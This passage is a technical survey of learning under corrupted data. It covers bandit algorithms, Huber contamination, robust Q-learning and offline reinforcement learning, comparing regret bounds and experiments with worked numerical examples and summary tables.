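No estimator can have a breakdown point above one half in these problems. Suppose five of ten scores are 5 and the other five are 9, and an adversary added one of the two groups. The data are the same whichever group is genuine, so any single estimate must be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

List-decodable learning avoids this problem by returning a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. For the scores above, the list would be 5 and 9. If a fraction α of the data is good, the data can contain at most 1/α separate groups of that size, so the list needs only about 1/α entries. With 30% good data, for example, there can be at most three such groups.

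In 2017, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant gave the first efficient algorithms for this problem with high-dimensional data. When the honest data have standard deviation at most σ in every direction, the best answer on the list is within about σ/√α of the true mean, up to logarithmic factors. With 20% honest data (α = 0.2), that is about 2.2σ, and collecting more data of the same quality does not remove this error. Picking the right answer from the list still takes information from outside the dataset. If the candidates are 2, 5 and 9, a few scores from a rater the designer trusts would be enough.

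## How much corruption can a learner tolerate when it chooses what to try?

A bandit learner's current estimates determine what data it collects next, whereas a statistician estimating a mean receives the same data whatever the estimate. If early rewards wrongly make an option look bad, the learner stops trying it and never receives the later rewards that would have corrected the mistake.

### How a few bad rewards remove the best option

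Active arm elimination, a standard bandit algorithm, is especially easy to fool. The learner pulls the arms in turn and keeps an average reward for each. After n pulls of an arm, its confidence interval extends a distance

w(n) = √(log(2KT/δ)/n)

on either side of the average, where K is the number of arms, T the number of rounds and δ the accepted chance of error. When one arm's interval lies entirely below another's, the learner drops the lower arm for good.

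Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and arm B with probability 0.5. The run lasts 100,000 rounds, and δ is 1%. On clean data the intervals separate after about 780 pulls of each arm. Each pull of B gives 0.3 less reward on average than a pull of A, so the regret is about 234.

Now an adversary turns every early reward from A into 0 and every early reward from B into 1. The averages differ by a full point, so the intervals separate after 71 pulls of each arm. The corruption totals about 92, spread over 142 of the 100,000 rounds. The learner plays B for the rest of the run and loses about 30,000 in reward. If it had kept pulling both arms equally often, the same corruption would have moved A's final average by only 0.001. Longer runs offer little protection because the number of rounds the adversary must corrupt grows only with log T, as Lykouris and colleagues point out.

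If the learner knows an upper limit C on the total corruption, it can widen each interval to w(n) + C/n, because corruption of C can't move an average of n rewards by more than C/n. With C = 100, the intervals still extend 1.9 on either side after 71 pulls, and the attack fails. But even when no rewards are corrupted, the learner now needs about 1,870 pulls of each arm to drop B, which raises its regret from 234 to about 560.

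Widening the intervals adds regret of order C per arm, regardless of the arm's gap Δ, which is the difference between its mean reward and the best arm's. The learner pulls an inferior arm about C/Δ more times, and each extra pull adds Δ to the regret.

### Several learners in a race

The total corruption C is usually unknown. Lykouris and colleagues handle this by running about log₂ T copies of the elimination algorithm and, in each round, letting copy ℓ play with probability 2^(−ℓ). The adversary must choose the corruption before the learner draws a copy, so a copy that plays once in 128 rounds receives, on average, 1/128 of the total. If C is at most 128, that is no more than one unit, which slightly wider confidence intervals can absorb. When a slow copy, meaning one that plays rarely, eliminates an arm, all the faster copies must drop it too. The learner can therefore act early on the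 fast copies' rough guess while the slow copies gather the evidence to correct it.

With probability 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

Σ [K·C·log(KT/δ) + log T]/Δ × log(KT/δ),

where the sum runs over the inferior arms. Corruption therefore multiplies the regret. A copy that is slow enough to be safe plays only about once in C rounds, so it takes C times as long to reach a verdict, and the faster copies can go on making the wrong choice in the meantime. This can make the guarantee worthless. In the two-arm example, 780 pulls of each arm by the copy that plays once in 128 rounds would take 200,000 rounds, twice the length of the run.

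### Corruption that adds instead of multiplying

Gupta and colleagues avoid permanent elimination altogether. Their algorithm, BARBAR, works in epochs of increasing length. In each epoch it pulls an arm about 1/(estimated gap)² times, up to a logarithmic factor, and it estimates the gaps from the previous epoch alone. An arm that looks bad still gets a few pulls, so the best arm can recover after an attack, and the influence of old corruption fades. The regret is at most of order

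K·C + Σ (log T/Δ) × log(K log T/δ).

The second term is close to the regret on clean data, so a small C does almost no harm. For example, suppose there are ten arms, 100,000 rounds, and gaps of 0.01, which is about the hardest clean problem of that size. Ignoring constants and logarithms, BARBAR's bound stays at its clean-data level until C reaches about 100. The layered algorithm's bound gets worse even when C is a small constant.

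No algorithm can avoid a loss proportional to C, even if it knows C. Lykouris and colleagues consider two arms with a gap of 1 and an adversary who makes them look identical for the first C rounds. During those rounds the learner can only guess, so it loses C/2 on average.

That left open whether the factor K was necessary. Gupta and colleagues show that the factor is unavoidable for BARBAR. If an adversary wipes out the best arm's rewards for one long epoch, all the arms look equally good, and BARBAR spends the next epoch pulling each of them about C times. The BARBAT algorithm, from Hu and Chen's *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025), prevents this by fixing the epoch lengths in advance and giving the spare pulls to the previous epoch's winner. It doesn't need C or T as an input, and the main terms of its regret are C + Σ log² T/Δ.

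Some older algorithms, built to cope with both random and fully adversarial rewards, have one fewer factor of log T in their regret, but they solve an optimisation problem in every round. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (Liu, Wang and Fang, 2025) shows that SAMBA also avoids that factor, with much simpler arithmetic. SAMBA keeps a probability for each arm and adjusts the probabilities a little after each reward. It stores no past rewards, so a corrupted reward enters the calculation only once. Its regret is of order K log T/Δ + C/Δ, with Δ now the smallest gap. Liu and colleagues call this asymptotically optimal, but dividing by Δ can make the corruption term large. For two adverts with click rates of 5% and 3%, it multiplies that term by 50. SAMBA's step size must also stay below a limit that depends on the gap, which the designer may not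 know.

### An adversary who sees the choice

BARBAR and the layered algorithm depend on the adversary not knowing which arm the learner is about to pull. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) studies the stronger adversary, who sees the pull before changing the reward, so randomising no longer helps the learner. If the learner knows C, widened intervals still work, with regret of order Σ log T/Δ + K·C. The paper also proves that no algorithm can avoid the K·C term.

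Not knowing C hurts the learner much more against this adversary. Suppose that whenever the learner pulls the best arm, the adversary lowers its reward to just below that of the second-best arm. To the learner, this looks like a clean problem in which the second-best arm is the best. If it is good at clean problems, it soon stops pulling the arm that looks inferior, and the adversary rarely has to corrupt another reward. An adversary limited to total corruption of order R can therefore inflict regret proportional to T on any learner whose regret on clean data is R, which means that learners that do better on clean data can be attacked with less corruption.

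Without assumptions about the gaps, the best possible clean regret grows like √T. An attacker with a budget of order √T, or about 1,000 over a million rounds, can successfully attack a learner that achieves this rate. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues for unknown C has regret of order √(KT) + K·C², up to logarithms, which also becomes linear in T when C is near √T. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* has a similar result for rewards that are a linear function of an action's features. If the learner knows C, its regret per round goes to zero as long as C grows slower than T/log T. If the learner doesn't know C, the bound has an extra C² term. Accepting higher regret on clean data may make the learner more tolerant of corruption.

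### Trusting unfamiliar actions less

In a linear contextual bandit, d numbers describe each available action, such as an article's topic and how well it matches the visitor's interests. The mean reward is θ·x, where x is this list of numbers and θ is unknown. The learner estimates θ by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. It then picks the action with the highest sum of predicted reward and uncertainty bonus. The bonus is proportional to

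u(x) = √(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x), where Σ = λI + w₁x₁x₁ᵀ + w₂x₂x₂ᵀ + …

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the weights w are all 1 in ordinary ridge regression. The uncertainty u(x) is large if the learner has tried few actions like x.

A corrupted reward does the most damage when the action is unfamiliar, because there is little other data to outweigh it. Earlier analyses assumed that every corrupted reward could do this much damage, and arrived at a corruption cost of order dC√T. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, give each observation the weight

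w = min(1, α/u(x)).

Suppose each advert has its own feature, λ = 1 and α = 0.1. The uncertainty about an advert is then 1/√(1 + N), where N is the total weight of its past rewards. The advert's first reward gets a weight of 0.1. Later rewards get more weight, reaching 0.5 when N is 24 and 1 when N is 99.

With these weights, a corruption of size c shifts the estimate of θ by at most α|c| relative to the uncertainty, so the total shift is at most αC. For noise of standard deviation about 1, He and colleagues set α to about √d/C, which keeps the total shift no larger than the effect of ordinary noise. The learner then learns about unfamiliar actions more slowly, which adds about dC to its regret. The total regret is d√T + dC up to logarithms, and lower bounds show that neither term can be improved.

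Unlike the cut-off in Huber's estimator, these weights depend only on how unfamiliar the action is, not on the size of the reward. The learner therefore does not have to recognise corruption, which can be hard if the false rewards look ordinary.

If C is unknown, the designer can guess a limit C̄. The regret is about d√T + dC̄ if the guess is high enough, but may be linear in T if it is too low. Guessing √T leaves the order of the clean regret unchanged and, over a million rounds, tolerates 1,000 fully corrupted rewards, or 0.1% of the total. A higher guess tolerates more corruption but increases the clean regret. He et al. prove that this trade-off is unavoidable, because a learner with clean regret R can suffer linear regret once C reaches order R/d.

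Varied contexts can make the problem easier. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* shows that when contexts are diverse enough to supply information in every direction, a learner can tolerate corruption while always picking the action with the highest predicted reward. Corruption adds a term in C to the learner's regret, and the learner doesn't need to know C. A site whose visitors have very different interests may come close to meeting the diversity condition, since serving them gives the learner varied information without deliberate exploration.

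The table gives the main terms of each bound, without constants and, for the last three rows, without logarithms.

| Source | Does the adversary see the choice first? | Does the learner know C? | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues, layered algorithm | No | No | K·C·Σ log² T/Δ |
| Gupta and colleagues | No | No | K·C + Σ log² T/Δ |
| Hu and Chen | No | No | C + Σ log² T/Δ |
| Liu and colleagues | No | No | C/Δ + K log T/Δ |
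| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | K·C + Σ log T/Δ |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | No | K·C² + √(KT) |
| He and colleagues, linear rewards | Yes | Yes | dC + d√T |
| He and colleagues, linear rewards | Yes | No | d√T for C up to √T, then linear in T |

### When a fixed share of the rewards is bad

A fixed budget for total corruption poorly describes errors that never stop. Basu, Maillard and Mathieu (2022), in *Bandits Corrupted by Nature*, give the example of a beekeeper who tries different treatments against varroa mites and counts the dead mites by hand. In one published dataset the average count was about 100. Random variation would give a standard deviation of 10, but the reported standard deviation was above 200. Some of that spread may be real and some may come from counting errors, and there is no obvious limit on the size of either.

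Basu and colleagues therefore use Huber contamination, with a fraction ε of false rewards, and measure regret by the true means. Their algorithm, HuberUCB, modifies the upper confidence bound (UCB) method, in which the learner always picks the arm with the highest sum of estimated mean and uncertainty bonus. HuberUCB replaces the average with Huber's estimator and uses a bonus that allows for contamination. After n pulls of an arm, the bonus in round t is

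[σ√(2L/n) + kL/(3n) + 2kc√(L/n) + 2kε] / [p − ε − √(L/(2n))] + b.

Here L = 2 log t, k is the estimator's cut-off, c is a constant that depends on ε, and p is the probability that an honest reward lies within k/2 of its mean. If the honest rewards are skewed, b accounts for the resulting bias, which is at most 2σ²/k.

As n grows, the terms that contain n become negligible, leaving 2kε/(p − ε) + b. The first term follows from the limit on each observation's pull. Replacing an honest reward with a false one changes its pull by at most 2k, so a fraction ε of false rewards changes the average pull by at most 2kε. Dividing by p − ε, which is roughly the share of rewards near the centre, converts this into a shift of the estimate, as in the formula for the influence function. For normal rewards with ε = 5% and k = 4σ, the shift could be as large as 0.44σ, however often the learner tries the arm.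 For small n, the denominator of the full formula is negative and the formula fails, so HuberUCB has to try every arm a minimum number of times, which grows with log t.

A lasting bias matters only if it changes which arm looks best. When the gaps between the arms' average rewards are large enough, HuberUCB's regret grows only like log T, as on clean data. When the gaps are too small, contamination can hide them. Suppose two adverts have click rates of 5% and 3%, and 5% of each advert's records are false. If the false records never show a click for the better advert but show one 38% of the time for the worse advert, both appear to have a click rate of 4.75%, and the learner cannot tell which is better however much data it collects.

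The lower bound in *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* applies when the gap between the arms' mean rewards is large enough to remain positive after corruption. It replaces the true gap Δ with a smaller one, Δ(1 − ε) − 2εσ. For two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.65 and 0.35, 5% contamination shrinks the gap from 0.30 to about 0.24. The minimum number of times a consistently good learner must pull the worse arm then rises by about two-thirds, but it is still proportional to log T.

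HuberUCB's guarantee is much weaker than this lower bound might suggest. At ε = 5%, the simplified version of the theorem applies only to gaps above about 2.3σ, whereas the lower-bound argument shows that contamination can hide gaps below about 0.1σ. The algorithm did better than its guarantee in a simulation by Basu and colleagues. The three arms had heavy-tailed rewards averaging 0.15, 0.3 and 0.57, and the false rewards centred on 100 for the two worse arms and on −1,000 for the best. They report that HuberUCB's regret levelled off, while methods designed only for heavy tails kept losing reward at a steady rate. They set k to 1.5σ, although the theorem requires at least 4σ.

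Agrawal, Mathieu and Basu (2023), in *CRIMED*, close the gap between the two bounds for normal rewards with known variance. They give an exact lower bound and an algorithm that attains it in long runs, for any ε below one half. HuberUCB also requires σ and ε as inputs. Basu and colleagues suggest estimating σ from the median absolute deviation, but regard ε as hard to estimate because corrupted rewards may lie among the uncorrupted ones.

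### Contamination when the context changes

With fixed arms, the learner can outlast a small bias, because the best arm still looks best. If the contexts keep changing, there may always be new cases in which two actions are nearly equal and a small bias tips the choice. Chen and colleagues study linear contextual bandits under Huber contamination. Up to constants, their algorithm's regret is

εσ√(K log(1/ε)) × T

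plus terms that grow more slowly than T. The learner therefore keeps losing a little in every round. As in estimating a mean, some error is unavoidable, and for normal noise its average square is at least of order ε²σ².

The loss depends on the noise σ and not on the range R of possible rewards, which can be far larger than σ. For example, a robot arm may behave predictably even though some movements need much more torque than others. With two actions, ε = 5%, σ = 0.01 and R = 1, the formula gives a loss of about 0.001 per round.

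Regression with the Huber loss can't match this. Chen and colleagues prove that for any convex loss, the squared error is at least of order ε³Rσ on some problems. This is larger than the unavoidable error when R exceeds σ/ε, which is 20σ at 5% contamination. Their method alternates between a least-squares fit and a search for better weights on the observations. Like the filter for high-dimensional means, it uses the pattern of the whole dataset to decide which observations to discount.

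### The same 5% under both models

Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.65, the other does so with probability 0.35, and 5% of the rewards over T rounds are corrupt. Each corrupt reward can be wrong by a full point, so the corruption budget C has to be about 0.05T. Even the best additive bound then allows regret that grows linearly with T.

If the 5% corruption falls on random rounds, the adversary can lower the better arm's apparent mean to 0.6175 and raise the other's to 0.3825. These means still differ by 0.235, so ordinary elimination finds the better arm. The table compares the corruption term of an additive bound, with its constant set to 1, to the regret of elimination with δ = 1%.

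| Rounds | C at 5% | Regret allowed by the C term | Regret of elimination, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 500 | about 330 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | about 430 |
| 100,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 5,000,000 | about 530 |

The budget bound also covers an adversary who can choose when to corrupt rewards. Moving both arms' mean rewards to 0.5 uses 0.15 of the budget per round if the budget counts only the larger of the two shifts, as Liu and colleagues do. A budget of 50,000 can therefore make the arms identical for 333,000 rounds. A learner that guesses loses 0.15 per round over those rounds, or 50,000 altogether. The total corruption is no larger than in the random case, but the adversary concentrates it enough to hide the gap between the arms.

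For the adverts with click rates of 5% and 3%, random contamination is enough to hide the gap, and regret is linear under both models. The budget bound is not useful here because it allows a loss of 50,000 clicks over a million rounds, while showing the worse advert every time would lose only 20,000.

### Which model fits which feedback

A budget suits corruption that is limited in total but may come all at once. Lykouris and colleagues mention fake reviews by a restaurant's competitors, and building work next door that temporarily makes the restaurant less pleasant. A week-long campaign of false ratings against a chatbot would be similar. In such cases, the learner mainly needs to be able to return to an option it has downgraded.

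The designer also has to consider what the attacker can see. A competitor who posts fake reviews in advance doesn't know whom the site will send to the restaurant, so it is reasonable to use the bounds for an adversary who commits first. A click-fraud bot sees which advert the site chose before deciding whether to click, so it matches the stronger adversary of Wang and colleagues, against whom a learner does much worse if it doesn't know C.

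A fixed contamination rate is a good model for errors that continue as long as the system runs, such as miscounted mites, sensor glitches, or a rater who hits the wrong button one time in twenty. The designer can then compare the error rate with the differences the learner has to detect. If five per cent of ratings are bad, they do little harm when one answer is much better than another, but they can permanently hide a difference of two percentage points.

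## Does corruption do more damage when decisions have long-term effects?

In a bandit, a false reward distorts the estimate for one option. When actions also change what happens next, the learner judges each action partly by its estimates for later states, so a false reward in one state also distorts estimates for the states that lead to it. The damage can grow with how far ahead the learner looks. It also depends on whether an adversary can target parts of the problem with little data.

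### How one false reward spreads

Q-learning is the standard example. It keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. The number estimates the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the learner sees a reward r and a next state s′, and moves the entry towards a new target:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

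Here α is the step size and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learner uses its current estimate for the next state instead of waiting for later outcomes. This is called bootstrapping.

Suppose a robot walks down a corridor and earns a reward of 1 at the end, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. In 1% of runs, a fault records the final reward as 1,000. The average recorded reward is then about 11, so the learned value of the last step is about 10 too high. The value of the step before it is about 9 too high, and the value ten steps back is about 3.5 too high, although every reward recorded at those earlier steps was correct. If every reward in a problem is too high by b on average, the errors add up to b(1 + γ + γ² + …) = b/(1 − γ), which is 10b for γ = 0.9 and 100b for γ = 0.99.

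The largest possible total reward grows by the same factor, so the error is no larger as a share of that total than in a bandit. But the difference between two choices is often a small part of the total. Suppose two routes differ in true value by 1, and the rewards along the worse route are 0.01 too high on average. At γ = 0.99, this error adds up to 1, enough to make the routes look equally good.

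Maity and Mitra (2024) prove in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* that under Huber contamination, ordinary Q-learning converges to the values that would be correct if the corrupted average rewards were the true ones. These can be arbitrarily far from the real values, however small the corrupted fraction ε is, because the false rewards can be arbitrarily large. In their example, going left earns d, going right earns −d, and the future is worth the same either way. If d = 1 and ε = 1%, an adversary can replace 1% of the left rewards with −199 and 1% of the right rewards with +199. The average reward then becomes −1 for left and +1 for right, so the learner goes right. Q-learning averages its rewards, so it has the mean's breakdown point of zero.

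The obvious fix is to keep all the rewards recorded for each state-action pair and take a robust average. Maity and Mitra (2025) note in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* that if the honest reward for a pair never varies, the median recovers it exactly after enough visits. Corruption then causes no error in the long run. For noisy rewards, they use a trimmed mean, which leaves an error of order σ√ε.

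A trimmed mean also has a small chance of failing badly, and in Q-learning a single wild estimate would spread to the values of other states. The algorithm therefore discards any estimate outside the range where an uncorrupted mean could plausibly lie. If the designer can't bound the rewards in advance, the algorithm widens this range over time until it is guaranteed to contain the true means.

### Learning in batches

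These algorithms update the table after every step, using a single observed next state each time. If a faulty sensor reports that the robot is in the wrong room, the value of the wrong room goes straight into the table. In July 2026, Maity and Mitra published a batched algorithm that copes with false next states as well as false rewards. It divides the run into long epochs and does the following in each:

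1. Leave the table unchanged for the whole epoch. At every step, file the observed reward under the current state and action, along with the table's best value for the observed next state.
2. For each state and action, take a trimmed mean of the filed rewards. Clip the filed next-state values to the range that the table can reach, and average them.
3. Clip the reward estimate to its plausible range.
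4. Add the reward estimate to γ times the next-state estimate, and move the table entry towards the sum.

The table must stay fixed during each epoch because the robust averages require honest values from the same distribution, and the next-state values would drift if the table changed. The algorithm needs few updates. For γ = 0.9 and 100 million steps, the theorem calls for 369 epochs of about 270,000 steps each and a step size of about one half.

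Let σ bound the standard deviation of the honest rewards, let M be the larger of σ and the limit on their mean size, and let ε_r and ε_s be the rates of false rewards and false next states. With high probability, every entry in the final table is within a constant times

M / [(1 − γ)^(5/2) √(λT)] + max( σ√ε_r/(1 − γ), Mε_s/(1 − γ)² )

of its true value, up to logarithms and a term that shrinks like 1/T. Here T is the number of steps and λ is the share of them spent on the least-visited state and action. More data shrinks the first term but not the second.

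The error of σ√ε_r in the average reward adds up over future steps, which gives the factor 1/(1 − γ). The term for false next states has a second such factor because each false state can introduce an error as large as the total future reward. With σ = M = 1 and both corruption rates at 1%, both terms equal 1 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, false rewards contribute 10 and false next states contribute 100. No true value can exceed 100 at that γ, so the guarantee is uninformative. A learner that looks about 100 steps ahead when 1% of transitions are false should expect to encounter one.

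In Maity and Mitra's 2025 bound, the corruption term is divided by λ, the share of steps spent on the rarest state-action pair. If that share is 0.1%, the term is multiplied by 1,000. Batching removes this factor. A Huber adversary can't choose which steps to corrupt, so the records for a rare pair are no more corrupt on average than the rest.

Maity and Mitra prove that no method can guarantee an error in the values below order σ√ε/(1 − γ), even if it sees a reward for every state and action at every step. The same rate appears in a problem with one state and one action. No method can estimate the mean reward to better than about σ√ε, and the learner collects that reward at every step, which multiplies the error by 1/(1 − γ). But an error in the values need not lead to a wrong decision, and in this example it can't, because there is only one action.

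The guarantee for the batched algorithm has demanding assumptions:

- The states and actions must fit in a finite table. With 100 equally common entries, γ = 0.9 and a 1% chance of failure, the theorem applies only after nearly 70 million steps.
- The designer must know upper limits on both corruption rates and on the honest rewards' mean and variance, as well as how rare the rarest pair is. The trimming rule also needs a reward corruption rate below about 8%.
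- Each state must be an independent draw from the long-run distribution, whereas a real robot's position depends on where it just was. The 2025 paper drops this assumption for false rewards, at the price of slower learning, and Maity and Mitra say that the same technique extends to the batched version.

A fixed policy that tries every action collects the data, so corruption cannot make the learner stop trying the best option, which was the main danger in bandits.

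Maity and Mitra tested the algorithm on a grid world with 100 states and 40 actions, replacing corrupted rewards with −1,000,000 and corrupted next states with random ones. Ordinary Q-learning failed at corruption rates of 1% and below. The batched version settled near the true values even at 20%, well above the theorem's limit. But they used γ = 0.5, so rewards more than a few steps away hardly counted, and the test provides little evidence about long horizons.

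### When the adversary can choose where to strike

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner can't act and has only records of what others did, such as years of treatment decisions by doctors. Each record holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider an adversary who inspects N records and replaces up to εN of them. Episodes last H steps, d known features describe each state-action pair, and the expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. This includes the tabular case, where each state-action pair has its own feature.

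They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a suboptimality gap below order dHε, even if the designer chooses which states and actions the dataset samples. The factor of H appears because the learner can lose the same amount at every step. The factor of d is more surprising, since filtering can estimate a d-dimensional mean with an error that doesn't grow with d. In that problem every record helps estimate the same mean, whereas here the learner may have to estimate d separate averages, each from its own share of the records, and the adversary can concentrate all its corruption on one of them.

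Suppose 10,000 records are divided equally among 20 actions, so each action has 500, and every reward is 0 or 1. At 1% corruption, the adversary can change 100 records. If they all belong to one action, 20% of that action's records are false. Suppose that action's recorded rewards average 0.7, and another action is known to be worth 0.6. The 0.7 may be correct, or the adversary may have raised the average from 0.5 by changing 100 zeros to ones. The data are the same in both cases, and in either case choosing the wrong action loses 0.1 per step. With 100 actions instead of 20, each would have only 100 records, so the adversary could replace every record of one action.

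As with the chatbot's medical questions, the adversary gains this power by choosing where to place the corruption, not by seeing the data. Zhang and colleagues point out that the adversary needs to change only the rewards.

### Coverage and pessimism

Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm that works backwards from the last step of an episode. At each step, it uses robust regression to predict the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, then picks the action with the highest prediction. Coverage is how well a dataset represents the states and actions that matter. Suppose the dataset covers every direction in feature space, and let ξ be its coverage in the least-covered direction (formally, the smallest eigenvalue of the features' average outer product). If the noise in the rewards is no larger than H, the gap due to corruption is of order H³ε/ξ.

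Since ξ can't exceed 1/d, the upper bound is at best dH³ε. It scales with d and ε in the same way as the lower bound but is larger by a factor of H², which is 100 for ten-step episodes. Once ε exceeds ξ, the upper bound gives no guarantee, because the adversary can replace all the data in the direction the data covers least.

Most real datasets contain little or no data on some actions. A learner that picks the action with the highest estimate will then tend to choose one that has little data and happens to be overestimated. An offline learner can't correct the error by trying the action, as an online learner would, so the usual remedy is pessimism, which means subtracting from each estimate a penalty that grows with its uncertainty. Bandit algorithms often add such a term instead, to encourage exploration.

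When some records are corrupt, the penalty must also account for the error they may cause. Zhang and colleagues add a term proportional to √ε times the uncertainty, and prove that the learned policy comes close to any comparison policy the dataset covers. The gap between the two is of order dH²√(κε), where κ measures how poorly the data cover the comparison policy. In the tabular case, κ is the largest ratio of how often that policy visits a state-action pair to how often the pair occurs in the data. The dependence on ε is worse than with full coverage. For example, when ε = 1%, √ε is ten times as large as ε.

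This method needs to know ε, or at least a good upper limit. With full coverage, the algorithm could work without it if its regression method could. Zhang and colleagues use a two-armed bandit to prove that the requirement is unavoidable when coverage is incomplete. Suppose 200 of 10,000 records are for arm A, with an average reward of 0.75, and the rest are for arm B, with an average of 0.5. If the data are clean, A is better. But if 1% of the records are corrupted, 100 of A's ones could originally have been zeros, which would make its true average 0.25. The learner sees the same records in both cases, so one that reliably finds the best arm in clean data has to choose A, and loses 0.25 per pull in the second case. A learner that knows ε is 1% can choose B, because half of A's records may be false but hardly any of B's can be. An online learner could instead pull A a few thousand more times,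 so that the same rate of corruption could affect only a small fraction of A's records.

### Weighting records by how much depends on them

Linear features describe most large problems poorly. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) allows any class of functions rich enough to contain the true values, including neural networks in principle. It adapts the uncertainty weights that He and colleagues used in linear bandits, which give less weight to rewards from unfamiliar actions.

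Without linear features, they need another definition of "unfamiliar". For a record z, they use

u(z) = max |f(z) − g(z)| / √(λ + Σ wⱼ (f(zⱼ) − g(zⱼ))²),

where the maximum is over pairs of functions f and g in the class, the sum is over all the records, the w are their weights and λ is a small constant. If two functions nearly agree on the rest of the data but differ sharply at z, then u(z) is large. That one record decides between them. The weight is again min(1, α/u(z)), with a smaller α giving more protection.

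In a bandit, the learner can set each weight as the reward arrives, but in a fixed dataset every weight depends on all the others. Ye and colleagues therefore start with all the weights at 1 and recompute them until none changes by more than a factor of two. They prove that this procedure always stops and that the approximate weights are good enough.

Ye and colleagues define the corruption level ζ as the total amount, over all n episodes, by which corruption shifts the expected reward plus next-state value. For linear problems with good coverage, corruption adds a term of order dζ/n to the suboptimality gap, which matches a lower bound they adapt from a construction by Zhang and colleagues. The algorithm needs ζ as an input. A designer who doesn't know ζ can set α to about 1/√n, which should tolerate a total corruption of up to about √n, by analogy with the online results.

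The experiments used ten value networks and measured uncertainty by how much they disagreed. Across three simulated walking and running robots and four kinds of corruption, the average return was 2,212.8, against 1,083.6 for the same method without weights. That average combines returns on very different scales, and more than half of the improvement comes from two of the twelve tests, both with the Half-Cheetah robot.

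### Adjusting the policy directly

Policy gradient methods run the current policy, estimate which changes to its parameters would raise the reward, and make a small change in that direction. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies these methods in the online setting. The adversary sees each action and its outcome, and can then replace the reward and next state in up to a fraction ε of episodes.

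No algorithm can guarantee a gap below ε/(2(1 − γ)) against this adversary, however many episodes it runs. The proof uses two problems that no single policy handles well and an adversary who can make either look like the other. Unlike the offline bound, this one has no factor of d. No algorithm was known to reach it without extra help, so the true limit may be higher.

The natural policy gradient fits a linear regression to the returns in each round and shifts the policy towards the actions with higher predicted returns. Zhang and colleagues prove that it partly resists corruption without any modification if the false rewards lie between 0 and 1. In that range, a fraction ε of bad episodes can raise the regression's average squared error by only about ε. The loss in reward is proportional to the square root of that error, so it is of order √ε.

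If the false rewards can be any size, ordinary regression fails. The paper's filtered policy gradient replaces it with a robust regression that filters records by their gradients, much as the filter for high-dimensional means filters data points. The squared error is then of order √ε and the gap is of order ε^(1/4). At 1% corruption, ignoring all other factors, the lower bound on the gap is 0.01, and the gap is 0.1 if the false rewards are bounded and 0.32 if they are unbounded.

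Neither method needs to know ε, but for exploration, both require the learner to be able to start episodes from a spread of states that covers wherever the best policy would go. Without such a starting distribution, the best guarantee in the paper is of order d²ε^(1/7), which is already about 0.5d² at 1% corruption.

The table lists the corruption terms, omitting constants, logarithms and the number of actions. The offline rows are for the best possible full coverage, except where κ appears.

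| Method | What the adversary controls | Guaranteed error | Lower bound | Does it need the corruption level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batched Q-learning (Maity and Mitra) | Contents of a random share ε of rewards | σ√ε/(1 − γ), in the values | Same order | Yes |
| Robust regression, full coverage (Zhang and colleagues) | Any εN records | dH³ε | dHε | No |
| The same with pessimism, partial coverage | Any εN records | dH²√(κε) | dHε | Yes |
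| Uncertainty weights, linear case (Ye and colleagues) | Changes of total size ζ | dζ/n | Same order | Yes |
| Natural policy gradient (Zhang and colleagues) | Any share ε of episodes, rewards in [0, 1] | √(κε), times a power of 1/(1 − γ) | ε/(1 − γ) | No |
| Filtered policy gradient | Any share ε of episodes, rewards of any size | √κ ε^(1/4), times a power of 1/(1 − γ) | ε/(1 − γ) | No |

Zhang and colleagues also built a neural-network version and tested it on six simulated robots. In 1% of episodes, the attack reversed the sign of the rewards and multiplied them by up to 64, with the multiplier chosen to do the most harm to each method. The standard method, TRPO, failed completely. The filtered version did about as well as TRPO does on clean data. With a multiplier of 100, the simulated Half-Cheetah trained with TRPO learned to run backwards. At that multiplier, the 1% of false episodes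 slightly outweigh the 99% of true ones on average.

Small multipliers did little harm even to TRPO, at least on the humanoid robot, and large multipliers made the false episodes easier for the filter to detect.

### Deep networks: Robust IQL

In the best-known test of classical robust statistics in deep offline learning, *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (2024), Yang, Zhong and colleagues corrupted 30% of the records in standard robot datasets, changing either the states, the actions, the rewards or the next states. The performance of several leading methods collapsed, but implicit Q-learning (IQL) did better. IQL trains its policy to imitate the actions in the dataset, giving more weight to those it estimates to be more valuable. Yang and colleagues attribute most of its robustness to this imitation step.

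IQL was most vulnerable to false next states, which gave its learning targets, r + γV(s′), a heavy-tailed distribution. IQL fits those targets by least squares. On the Hopper, a one-legged robot, IQL's score fell to 1.3, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

Robust IQL changes ordinary IQL in three ways. It rescales the observations, fits the value networks with the Huber loss to limit the influence of extreme targets, and takes a low quantile of the predictions from several value networks. Ordinary IQL takes the lower of two predictions, which penalises doubtful records but can lower the values without limit when the targets are heavy-tailed. A quantile gives a milder penalty that the designer can adjust.

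| Average score over twelve tests | IQL | Robust IQL |
|---|---|---|
| Random corruption | 43.6 | 60.0 |
| Adversarial corruption | 33.1 | 56.2 |

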